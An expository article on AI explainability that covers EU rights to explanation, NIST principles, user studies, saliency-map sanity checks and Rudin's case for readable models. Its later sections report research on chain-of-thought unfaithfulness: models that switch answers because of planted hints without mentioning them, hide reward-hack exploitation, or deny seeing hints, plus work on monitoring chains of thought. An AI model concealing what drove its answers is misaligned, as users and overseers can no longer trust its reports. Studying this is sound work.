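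The ruling gives applicants less help with checking whether an explanation is true. If a company believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must hand the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. The Court ruled that the GDPR does not allow an Austrian law that generally denied access in such cases. Even so, an applicant may have to rely on an official to compare the explanation with the model.

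The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. If a loan officer makes the decision after reading the model's output, the applicant may be able to use Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* instead. It covers decisions that a company or public body bases on output from certain high-risk systems, including those used for credit scoring. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

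It is less clear when this right begins. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, and the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, in *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026), notes that the 2026 amendments leave that date unchanged. The European Union's amending regulation (2026) does not list Article 86 among the postponed provisions, so the article appears to apply already. But under the same regulation, the section of the Act that classifies systems like credit scoring as high-risk does not apply until 2 December 2027. Since Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, it is unclear whether anyone can rely on it before then.

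### Four principles from an American standards agency

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published principles for systems that are meant to be explainable. They are proposals and bind nobody. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, set out four:

- *Explanation:* a system supplies "accompanying evidence or reason(s)" for what it produces or how it works.
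- *Meaningful:* its explanations are "understandable to the intended consumer(s)".
- *Explanation Accuracy:* the explanation "correctly reflects the reason for generating the output", or is accurate about how the system works.
- *Knowledge Limits:* the system runs only "under conditions for which it was designed", and only if it is confident enough in its output.

A clear but false letter to the refused applicant could satisfy the Explanation and Meaningful principles but would fail Explanation Accuracy, which is why Phillips and colleagues separate them. They also acknowledge that accuracy and meaningfulness can conflict, because a full account of a system may be too detailed for most of its users. They allow a simple explanation to leave out details that only experts would want.

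The Knowledge Limits principle concerns the system more than its explanations. If the lender's records contain only people with salaries, the model should decline to assess a self-employed applicant. Telling the applicant that the model can't assess them would help them more than a clear explanation of an unreliable decision to refuse the loan.

### Three levels of evaluation

Phillips and colleagues say that work on measuring whether explanations are meaningful is ongoing. In 2017, Doshi-Velez and Kim had proposed sorting such evaluations by how close they come to real use.

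In an *application-grounded* evaluation, real users do the real task. The lender would give its loan officers real applications, with and without explanations, and count how many of the model's mistakes they caught each way. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing how much the explanations help users against how much explanations from other people help on the same task, which is a demanding standard.

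A *human-grounded* evaluation also uses people but simplifies the task. Volunteers might predict what the model will do with invented applicants. They are cheaper to recruit than loan officers, and the researcher can control how hard the task is. The experiments on rules about aliens' food and medicine are human-grounded.

A *functionally-grounded* evaluation involves no people. The researcher measures a stand-in for understanding, such as the number of conditions in a rule.

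The simpler levels of testing depend on evidence from the more demanding ones. Counting a rule's conditions is informative only if earlier experiments have shown that people understand shorter rules better, and predicting the model's output matters to the lender only if loan officers who predict well also make better decisions. Much of this evidence is missing. Moshkovitz and colleagues found user studies in only 11% of the papers they counted. In 2025, Ashley Suh and colleagues searched more than 18,000 papers related to explainability and found human studies in fewer than 1%. Their search covered a much broader literature, and they probably missed some studies because they relied on search terms to find them, but both counts suggest that most claims about understandable explanations have never been tested with people.

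### Simulation tests, step by step

A simulation test measures understanding by asking people to predict what a model will do. In the forward version, as Doshi-Velez and Kim describe it, a person receives an explanation and an input and has to give the model's output. A careful version for the loan model could go like this:

1. Show the participants several applicants and the model's decisions, without explanations.
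2. Ask them to predict the decisions for some new applicants.
3. Show them explanations of the earlier decisions.
4. Ask for predictions about another set of new applicants.
5. Compare the two scores.

The correct answer is always the model's decision, even if the model is wrong about who will repay.

The comparison in step 5 matters because people can score well without understanding much about the model. The model refuses five of the eight kinds of applicant, so a participant who always answers "refused" is right 63% of the time. The proxy "approve anyone with a high income" scores 88%. An experienced loan officer might also do well by guessing who will repay, if the model usually gets that right. If participants could see an explanation of the case they had to predict, such as "refused because of a blemished record", they could read the answer from it.

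In counterfactual simulation, the participant receives an input, the model's output and an explanation, and has to work out what change to the input would lead to a different output. For the refused applicant, either a clean payment record or a long time in the job would be enough. A participant who knows the whole rule can find both answers, but one who has only the applicant's Shapley values might conclude that the record and the job both have to change. The income proxy gives no answer, because it predicts that this applicant would already be approved. A counterfactual test would therefore reveal a weakness that the proxy's 88% does not show.

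Doshi-Velez and Kim also suggest showing people pairs of explanations and asking which is better. This test is easier to run, but it measures which explanation people prefer.

### What people learned from explanations

In 2020, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal ran both kinds of simulation test with about 30 trained students, who gave more than 2,100 answers. One set of models judged whether film reviews were positive, and the other used census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Hase and Bansal balanced the cases so that participants could not succeed by working out the true answer instead of the model's. In the forward test, they withheld explanations of the cases that participants had to predict.

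Hase and Bansal compared five methods, and few clearly helped. LIME raised the students' accuracy by about 11 percentage points on the census data but did not clearly improve it on the film reviews. A method that compares each case with a typical example raised accuracy by about 10 points in the counterfactual tests. Both estimates had margins of error of roughly nine points, so the real gains could be small. The students also rated the explanations, but there was no evidence that the ratings predicted how much an explanation helped. This is a good reason to distrust evaluations based only on which explanation people prefer.

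Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether seeing inside a simple model helps people use it. Their experiments had 3,800 participants in total. In the main design, lay people recruited online estimated apartment prices with the help of a model that used either two features or eight. Some participants could see that the model was a linear regression and read its weights, while for others it was a black box. All saw the same apartments and predictions, so only the presentation of the model differed. For each apartment, participants first guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction, then gave their own estimate of the price.

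As expected, participants who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions. But on typical apartments, where following the model would have improved people's estimates, the groups did not differ significantly in how closely they followed it. Participants who could see the weights were also worse at noticing and correcting for the model's large mistakes. Wortman Vaughan and Wallach think information overload was the likely cause. With more numbers to look at, people may have paid less attention to what was odd about the apartment.

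Because the groups saw identical predictions, the difference almost certainly came from the display. Professionals may react differently. An estate agent might notice a strange apartment whatever else was on the screen, and a loan officer who used the same three-condition rule every day would soon stop finding it distracting.

Even people with professional training can misread explanations. In 2020, Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues watched 11 data scientists use two popular tools, SHAP and a type of readable model that plots the effect of each feature, and then surveyed another 197. The researchers had planted common faults in the data. For example, they replaced the ages of some high earners with the average age of 38, which made the model treat 38-year-olds as unusually likely to earn a lot. A careful reader could have spotted the spike at 38 in the charts and looked for its cause.

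Few of the data scientists could accurately describe what the charts showed, and many trusted the tools too much. Some came up with reasons why a suspicious pattern made sense. The study shows that experts can misread an accurate chart, a problem that a functionally-grounded evaluation would never reveal. It had no comparison group without the tools, so it can't show that the tools made anyone's work worse.

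### Understanding, trust and better decisions

Explanations can change how well people understand a model, how much they trust it and how good their decisions are, and these need not change together. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025), a review of 100 publications, describes earlier classifications that treat users' mental models, trust and task performance as separate things to measure.

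Sometimes a good explanation should reduce trust. Wortman Vaughan and Wallach retell the case of a teacher evaluation system that rated one teacher very differently from one year to the next. The system relied only on students' test scores. An explanation that made this clear would have given the school's administrators a reason to trust the ratings less. A researcher who measured success by trust would have recorded the explanation as a failure.

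In 2025, Zahra Atf and Peter Lewis combined the results of 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between the explainability of AI systems and users' trust in them. This correlation doesn't show whether that trust is warranted. In a 2025 experiment by Gaole He and colleagues, about 300 participants judged loan applications with AI advice, and some could ask questions about the advice in a conversation instead of reading a dashboard. The conversation improved their understanding and increased their trust, but people in both groups still relied on the system when it was wrong. A more fluent version that used a language model made this over-reliance worse. Gaole He's team suspects that the explanations made people think they understood the system more deeply than they did.

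Explanations don't seem to improve people's decisions either. A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues covered 106 experiments in which people worked with AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Whether the AI explained its output made no significant difference to this result. Comparisons across such varied experiments can hide real effects, but a 2022 meta-analysis by Max Schemmer and colleagues, which compared AI predictions with and without explanations, also found that explanations did not improve people's performance.

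If these averages apply to the lender, its loan officers would catch about as many wrong refusals with an explanation as with the recommendation alone. The averages are less relevant to the applicant, who has no prediction to make. An experiment designed around the applicant could give people refusal letters, some based on incorrect data, and count how many of the wrong refusals they successfully challenged. This would be closer to the Court of Justice's view that the main purpose of the right to an explanation is to enable people to contest a decision.

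### Whether the test is too strict for large models

A simulation test suits a loan model with two possible outputs. A language model can answer the same question in countless ways, and not even its developers could predict its answer word for word. If understanding a model required predicting its exact output, no explanation of a language model could succeed. The requirement would also be strange for models that people value for doing things people cannot. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's chess seem to have learned something, yet afterwards they still matched AlphaZero's solutions to only about half of the new puzzles.

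This is a good objection to having participants predict whole outputs, but they could instead predict whether a language model will refuse a request, or whether its answer will change if a name in the question does. In 2023, Yanda Chen and colleagues proposed a test of this kind for explanations that language models write about their own answers. If a model answers that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. The test uses only related questions like this one, for which the explanation implies an answer, and checks whether the model gives that answer. Chen and colleagues found that explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now old models, led to too many wrong predictions, and that convincing explanations did not reliably lead to fewer.

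A narrower test is also easier to pass, especially if the people who developed the explanation method choose the questions. It is better to base the questions on what the recipient needs the explanation for. A regulator who suspects age discrimination, for example, needs to predict whether changing an applicant's age would change the decision, and could understand a model well enough for that without being able to predict much else about it.

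## Whether the explanation is true of the model

Suppose the lender sends the applicant a letter saying they were refused because they have moved house three times in two years, and people who move often tend to miss payments. The letter is clear, and the applicant may well believe it, but the lender's model has only three features, and none concerns addresses. The applicant could follow the letter by staying at one address for years, and still be refused after changing jobs again.

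*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation *plausible* if people find it convincing and *faithful* if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. The letter is plausible but not faithful. An explanation can also be faithful without being plausible. Doctors would find it hard to believe that asthma protects people from dying of pneumonia, but the pneumonia model treated asthma that way, and a hospital would need to know.

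Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about false explanations that people believe. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that someone will reoffend, together with an explanation, and assumes the explanation describes how the model reached that prediction. If it doesn't, the mistake could affect that person's sentence.

### Why readers cannot judge faithfulness

Asking people whether an explanation seems right measures only its plausibility because, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation.

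An explanation that helps users make better decisions isn't necessarily faithful to the model either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users make better decisions because they trust the model more when the highlighted words look sensible, but the highlights don't show which words the model used. A simulation test, which compares people's predictions with the model's real outputs, gives better evidence of faithfulness. Even so, people can predict an output correctly from a false account of how the model produced it.

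### Testing explanations on a randomised network

One way to test faithfulness is to damage the model and see whether the explanation changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, did this for saliency maps, which are heatmaps of the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered to a network. Their main test works like this:

1. Take a trained image network and make a saliency map for a picture, such as a photograph of a bird.
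2. Replace the parameters in the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and make the map again.
3. Do the same to the next layer down, and continue until the whole network is random.
4. Compare each new map with the original.

By the end, the network has lost everything it learned, so a map that still looks the same cannot have depended on that learning. It would be as if the lender replaced its model with a coin toss and its automated letters still listed the same reasons.

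Two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, failed because their maps did not change no matter how much of the network was random. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed. Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on data with shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten zero as relevant.

The maps that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces the outlines in a picture without using a network. A neat outline of a bird is easy to mistake for evidence that the network recognised the bird by its shape.

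Passing the test proves much less than failing it, because a map can depend on the network's parameters and still misrepresent how the network uses them. Whether a method fails can also depend on the details of the test. For a method called Integrated Gradients, the bird's outline remained visible after several layers had been randomized. The maps stayed similar to the originals if the researchers ignored whether each pixel counted for or against the output, but when they took this into account, the similarity disappeared almost as soon as they randomized the top layers.

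The pictures used can also affect the test result. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes tests on pictures with more than one object, only one of which determined the correct label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the relevant object and passed. A likely reason is that in a photograph of a single bird, the outline is the obvious thing to highlight whatever the network has learned, so the original test gave the method little chance to show a difference. The paper also acknowledges that nobody knows what the "correct" map would be.

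### What the tests assume

Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions behind the tests that researchers were using:

- *Same decisions, same reasoning.* If two models always make the same predictions, they reason in the same way, so a method that explains them differently is unfaithful.
- *Similar cases, similar reasoning.* If two inputs are nearly identical and get the same output, their explanations should be nearly identical too.
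- *Separate contributions.* Each part of the input contributes independently, so erasing the parts that an explanation calls important should change the output.

At least two of these assumptions fail in the loan example. The lender's rule and the points model make the same eight decisions, but one checks conditions and the other adds up points. Accurate descriptions of the two calculations would differ, so they would count as unfaithful under the assumption about decisions. Erasure has the same weakness as Debrief's method. For an applicant with all three features in their favour, erasing the clean record doesn't change the decision, so a true explanation that mentioned the record could fail the test.

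Researchers who use different tests can therefore reach different conclusions about the same explanation. Although Moshkovitz and colleagues found that 56% of the papers they counted claimed to test faithfulness, a doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), still calls faithfulness "an open validation problem". *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) notes that the faithfulness of methods that score the importance of each input varies with the task and the model, and cites theoretical work suggesting that their faithfulness may be impossible to guarantee.

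Jacovi and Goldberg think researchers should stop classifying methods as faithful or unfaithful. A simplified explanation leaves something out, so someone can always find an input where it is wrong. They would rather ask whether a method is faithful enough to be useful for a particular model, task or group of inputs. This is a sensible standard, although they leave open how to measure it.

### Rudin's case for readable models

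"Explanations must be wrong," Rudin writes. If a readable explanation matched a black box in every case, the lender could use it instead of the black box. Otherwise, some people will get a false explanation. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one applicant in ten, and applicants can't tell whether theirs is wrong. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) make the same point as a paradox in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*. They argue that if a model still needs a second model to explain it, the explanation must be either unfaithful or not known to be faithful.

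Perfect agreement would not be enough either, because a copy can give the same outputs for different reasons. Rudin considers a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in the data she has studied, so a copy that uses race might predict the model's outputs fairly well. Someone relying on that copy would conclude that the model predicts a person's arrest because they are black, although the model never uses race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this kind of mistake when it fitted a linear model that included race to COMPAS's scores, then claimed that COMPAS depended on race. She argues that COMPAS may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history.

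This is why Rudin wants readable models for high-stakes decisions. She argues that the difference in accuracy is often insignificant when the data consist of meaningful features, despite the usual objection that readable models are less accurate. The short CORELS rule list from Florida was about as accurate as COMPAS. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Much larger gains came from reading the results, finding errors in the data and trying again.

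Rudin suggests a rule that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody may deploy a black box if an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker version would only require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. In the lender's case, the stronger rule seems hard to object to. The lender's decision depends on three conditions, and a complicated model that approved the same people would only make refusals harder to contest.

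### True but incomplete explanations

Rudin's argument works best against explanations that are copies of a model, because a copy is meant to match the model in every case. But an explanation can be true without covering every case. "The lender refuses everyone with a blemished record and a short time in their job" is true of the loan rule without exception. It omits income, so the lender could not use it to make decisions, but the refused applicant can learn something true about their own case from it.

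Leaving too much out can make an explanation useless, though. Rudin shows a photograph of a dog with two nearly identical saliency maps, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". Even if both maps correctly show which parts of the image the network uses, neither explains why it would choose one label over the other. So a simplification has to be true and also answer the question someone asked.

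Readable models also need testing. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone proves it. Researchers often treated attention, the weights a network gives to different parts of its input, as readable by design, but later studies raised doubts about whether these weights explained the outputs. This doubt does not apply to the loan rule, because anyone can work through it by hand.

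People's explanations are a poor standard for models, even though it may seem unfair to expect more of a model than of a person. Lipton remarks that people may make decisions by one process and explain them by another. A loan officer's account of a refusal would then also be post hoc, and people routinely accept such accounts. But Lipton also cites reports that universities and employers have attributed decisions to qualities such as "leadership" when the real reason was often race or gender. A lender can also rerun a model with one fact changed, which nobody can do with a loan officer's memory of a decision.

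The most serious difficulty for Rudin's position is that nobody knows how to build a readable equivalent of a large language model. She seems to accept this. In a 2026 paper, Moshkovitz and colleagues, including Rudin, prefer readable models "when feasible" but say that post hoc methods are often the only tools available for language models. Her earlier argument was mainly about decisions like bail and credit, so this doesn't contradict it. But people who need to understand a language model can't follow her advice unless they can do without the model.

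### Chain of thought as a chain of reasoning

Many language models produce a chain of thought, intermediate text that comes before the answer and looks like an explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model asked to find the perimeter of a right triangle with short sides of 5 cm and 12 cm. The model writes that the third side is the square root of 25 + 144, which is 13, and that 5 + 12 + 13 = 30.

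A language model's written reasoning looks very much like the "easily understood chain of reasoning" that van Lent and colleagues wanted in 2004, and it is far more complete than any answer in Full Spectrum Command. They had hoped to guarantee that behaviour and explanation matched by generating both from the same source. A language model also produces its reasoning and its answer with the same network. But the network does a great deal of calculation that never appears as text, so the written reasoning can leave out how the model reached its answer.

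According to Barez and colleagues, Jack Lindsey and others found that Claude 3.5 Haiku solves 36 + 59 partly by looking up the approximate sum of a number near 36 and a number near 60. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in school, adding the ones and carrying the 1. That method works, but it doesn't accurately describe what the model did. Lipton's remark about people seems to apply to this model too.

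Mistakes in the written steps can also show that the answer came from somewhere else. Barez and colleagues describe cases from *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) in which a model makes an error and later corrects it without saying so. For example, it might calculate the third side of a triangle as 16, then use 13 when adding up the perimeter. A reader who followed the written steps would get the wrong perimeter.

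### What happens when researchers plant a hint

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that something in the prompt could change a model's answer without appearing in its chain of thought. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 example questions whose correct answer was always in the same position, such as option B. The models then often chose B on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote detailed arguments for it that never mentioned the pattern. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. The forum post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* disputes the wider conclusions but accepts that this result rules out the simplest picture, in which the question affects the answer only through the chain of thought.

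In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, which, unlike those models, were trained to reason at length. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. When a model switched to the answer the hint suggested, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), which later used the same design, lists six kinds of hint. One appeals to the user's opinion, and another to consistency with an earlier answer. A third marks the answer with a visual pattern, and a fourth puts it in the question's metadata. The last two reveal it through the code that grades the test or through information the model should not have.

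Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a detailed explanation could still omit what had changed the answer. Models rewarded in training for exploiting hints learned to do so, but mentioned it in less than 2% of cases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 are now old, and they may have been an improvement on earlier models. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) reports that models trained to reason mention hints significantly more often than other models do.

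Barez and colleagues conclude from results like these that a chain of thought is not an explanation unless someone verifies it. They want researchers to test directly whether the steps cause the answer, for example by changing a step and seeing whether the answer changes. They examined 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought and estimated that 244 treated it as a way to interpret the model, including 16 of the 42 papers on medicine.

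Their definition of faithfulness is unusually strict, though, because it requires the written reasoning to be sound, to affect the answer and to include all the relevant causes. An accurate record of a bad argument would therefore be unfaithful, even though someone looking for the model's mistakes would want that record.

### When the model needs to write things down

A hint such as "the answer is A" is simple enough for a model to use without writing anything. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (METR, 2025) argues that the results might be different for hints that take work to use. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote mathematics problems that the models failed in all ten attempts, then added clues of varying difficulty. One clue was an email containing a riddle about a donkey eating pasta, and the answer to the problem was the answer to the riddle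 plus 4.

METR then looked at 21,272 runs in which the clue was too hard for the model to use without written reasoning. It found only three in which the model may have neither shown its main steps nor mentioned the clue.

This result depends on a relaxed definition of faithfulness. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 × 2" and the model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, and later adds 7. METR counts this as faithful under this definition because the steps are there, even though the model misstates where they came from. By the stricter standard of mentioning the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even when the clues were hard. To make the models use the clues, METR also used a prompt that it calls rather unnatural, so the rates may differ in ordinary use.

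METR mainly wanted to know whether someone can detect what a model is doing, and for that purpose the dream is good evidence. A second model that read the chains of thought without seeing the clues recognised 99.3% of the runs that had used one, and wrongly flagged about 4% of the runs that hadn't. But an applicant who receives a text as an explanation will probably believe its false statements, whereas an investigator who treats it as evidence can learn from them.

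This accounts for much of the disagreement with Barez and colleagues, who worry about people taking the text at face value. A chain of thought comes closest to the 2004 ideal when the model needed the steps it wrote to reach its answer. If the model could have answered without them, the text may be a true account or a justification made up to fit the answer, and a reader can't tell which.

### Whether leaving something out makes an explanation unfaithful

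In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) reply more directly to Barez and colleagues. They argue that a chain of thought that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, because no short text can mention everything that affects a network. To test this, they applied two other tests to chains that had failed the hint test.

| Test | What the researchers do | When the chain counts as faithful |
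|---|---|---|
| Hint mention | Add a hint that changes the answer | The chain mentions the hint |
| Filler | Replace the chain with three dots | The answer changes |
| Unlearning | Train the model to forget one step of the chain | The answer changes for at least one step |

At least 80% of the chains failed the hint test with every model, dataset and kind of hint, but many of these passed another test. For the smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the chains that the researchers could evaluate passed the unlearning test in every setting. Gemma, another small model, did better on the filler test and worse on the unlearning test, so the results of these two alternative tests also conflict.

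Zaman and Srivastava also had the models write many chains for each question. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of Gemma's chains mentioned it rose to almost 90% with 16 chains. For the other two models, it stayed below 50%. Writing more chains made little difference when the hint was in the metadata or in a visual pattern. The researchers take the rise as a sign of incompleteness, since a model that sometimes mentions a hint can report it.

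They are right that a missing hint doesn't prove the rest of a chain false. But their alternative tests show only that the text affects the answer, not that it gives the reader the real reasons. A model could write a bad argument for the professor's answer and then give that answer because of the argument, which would pass the filler test. Someone who receives a single explanation also gets no benefit from the other 15.

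How much an omission matters depends on what the reader needs to know. Suppose the lender used a language model, and an applicant's age changed the model's decision. If the chain of thought discussed only income and payment history, every sentence in it might be true, but a regulator looking for age discrimination would still draw the wrong conclusion.

### Measurements from 2026

Young repeated the hint test on 12 models whose parameters anyone can download, using 498 questions. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Of the 12 models, ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint least often, in 39.7% of its cases, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale most often, in 89.9%. A model's training method predicted this share better than its size did. The low rates from 2025 therefore do not hold for all models, though even the best model left out the hint about one time in ten.

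Acknowledgment rates also varied widely with the kind of hint. Models acknowledged 35.5% of hints based on consistency with an earlier answer and 53.9% of hints based on the user's opinion. Young also describes a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A model's overall rate is therefore a poor guide to whether it will acknowledge a particular influence. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) recounts earlier findings that some models even denied seeing hints they had used.

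Young also searched the models' text for keywords that referred to the hints. These keywords appeared in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but in only about 28.6% of the final answers. He suggests that the models recognise the hints' influence and then suppress it. That is possible, but final answers are usually short and leave out most of the reasoning. A keyword can also appear without any admission that the hint mattered. Either way, a person who sees only the final answer will seldom learn about the hint.

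The numbers also depend on who or what judges the cases. When Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints based on the user's opinion, some methods agreed with each other hardly more often than chance. Differences of a few points between models therefore should not count for much.

METR's near-perfect detection results may not carry over to other models either. Young cites Meek and colleagues, who found that monitorability, or how well others can tell what a model is doing from its chain of thought, varied sharply between model families. They also found that a model can appear faithful but still be hard to monitor if it leaves out key factors.
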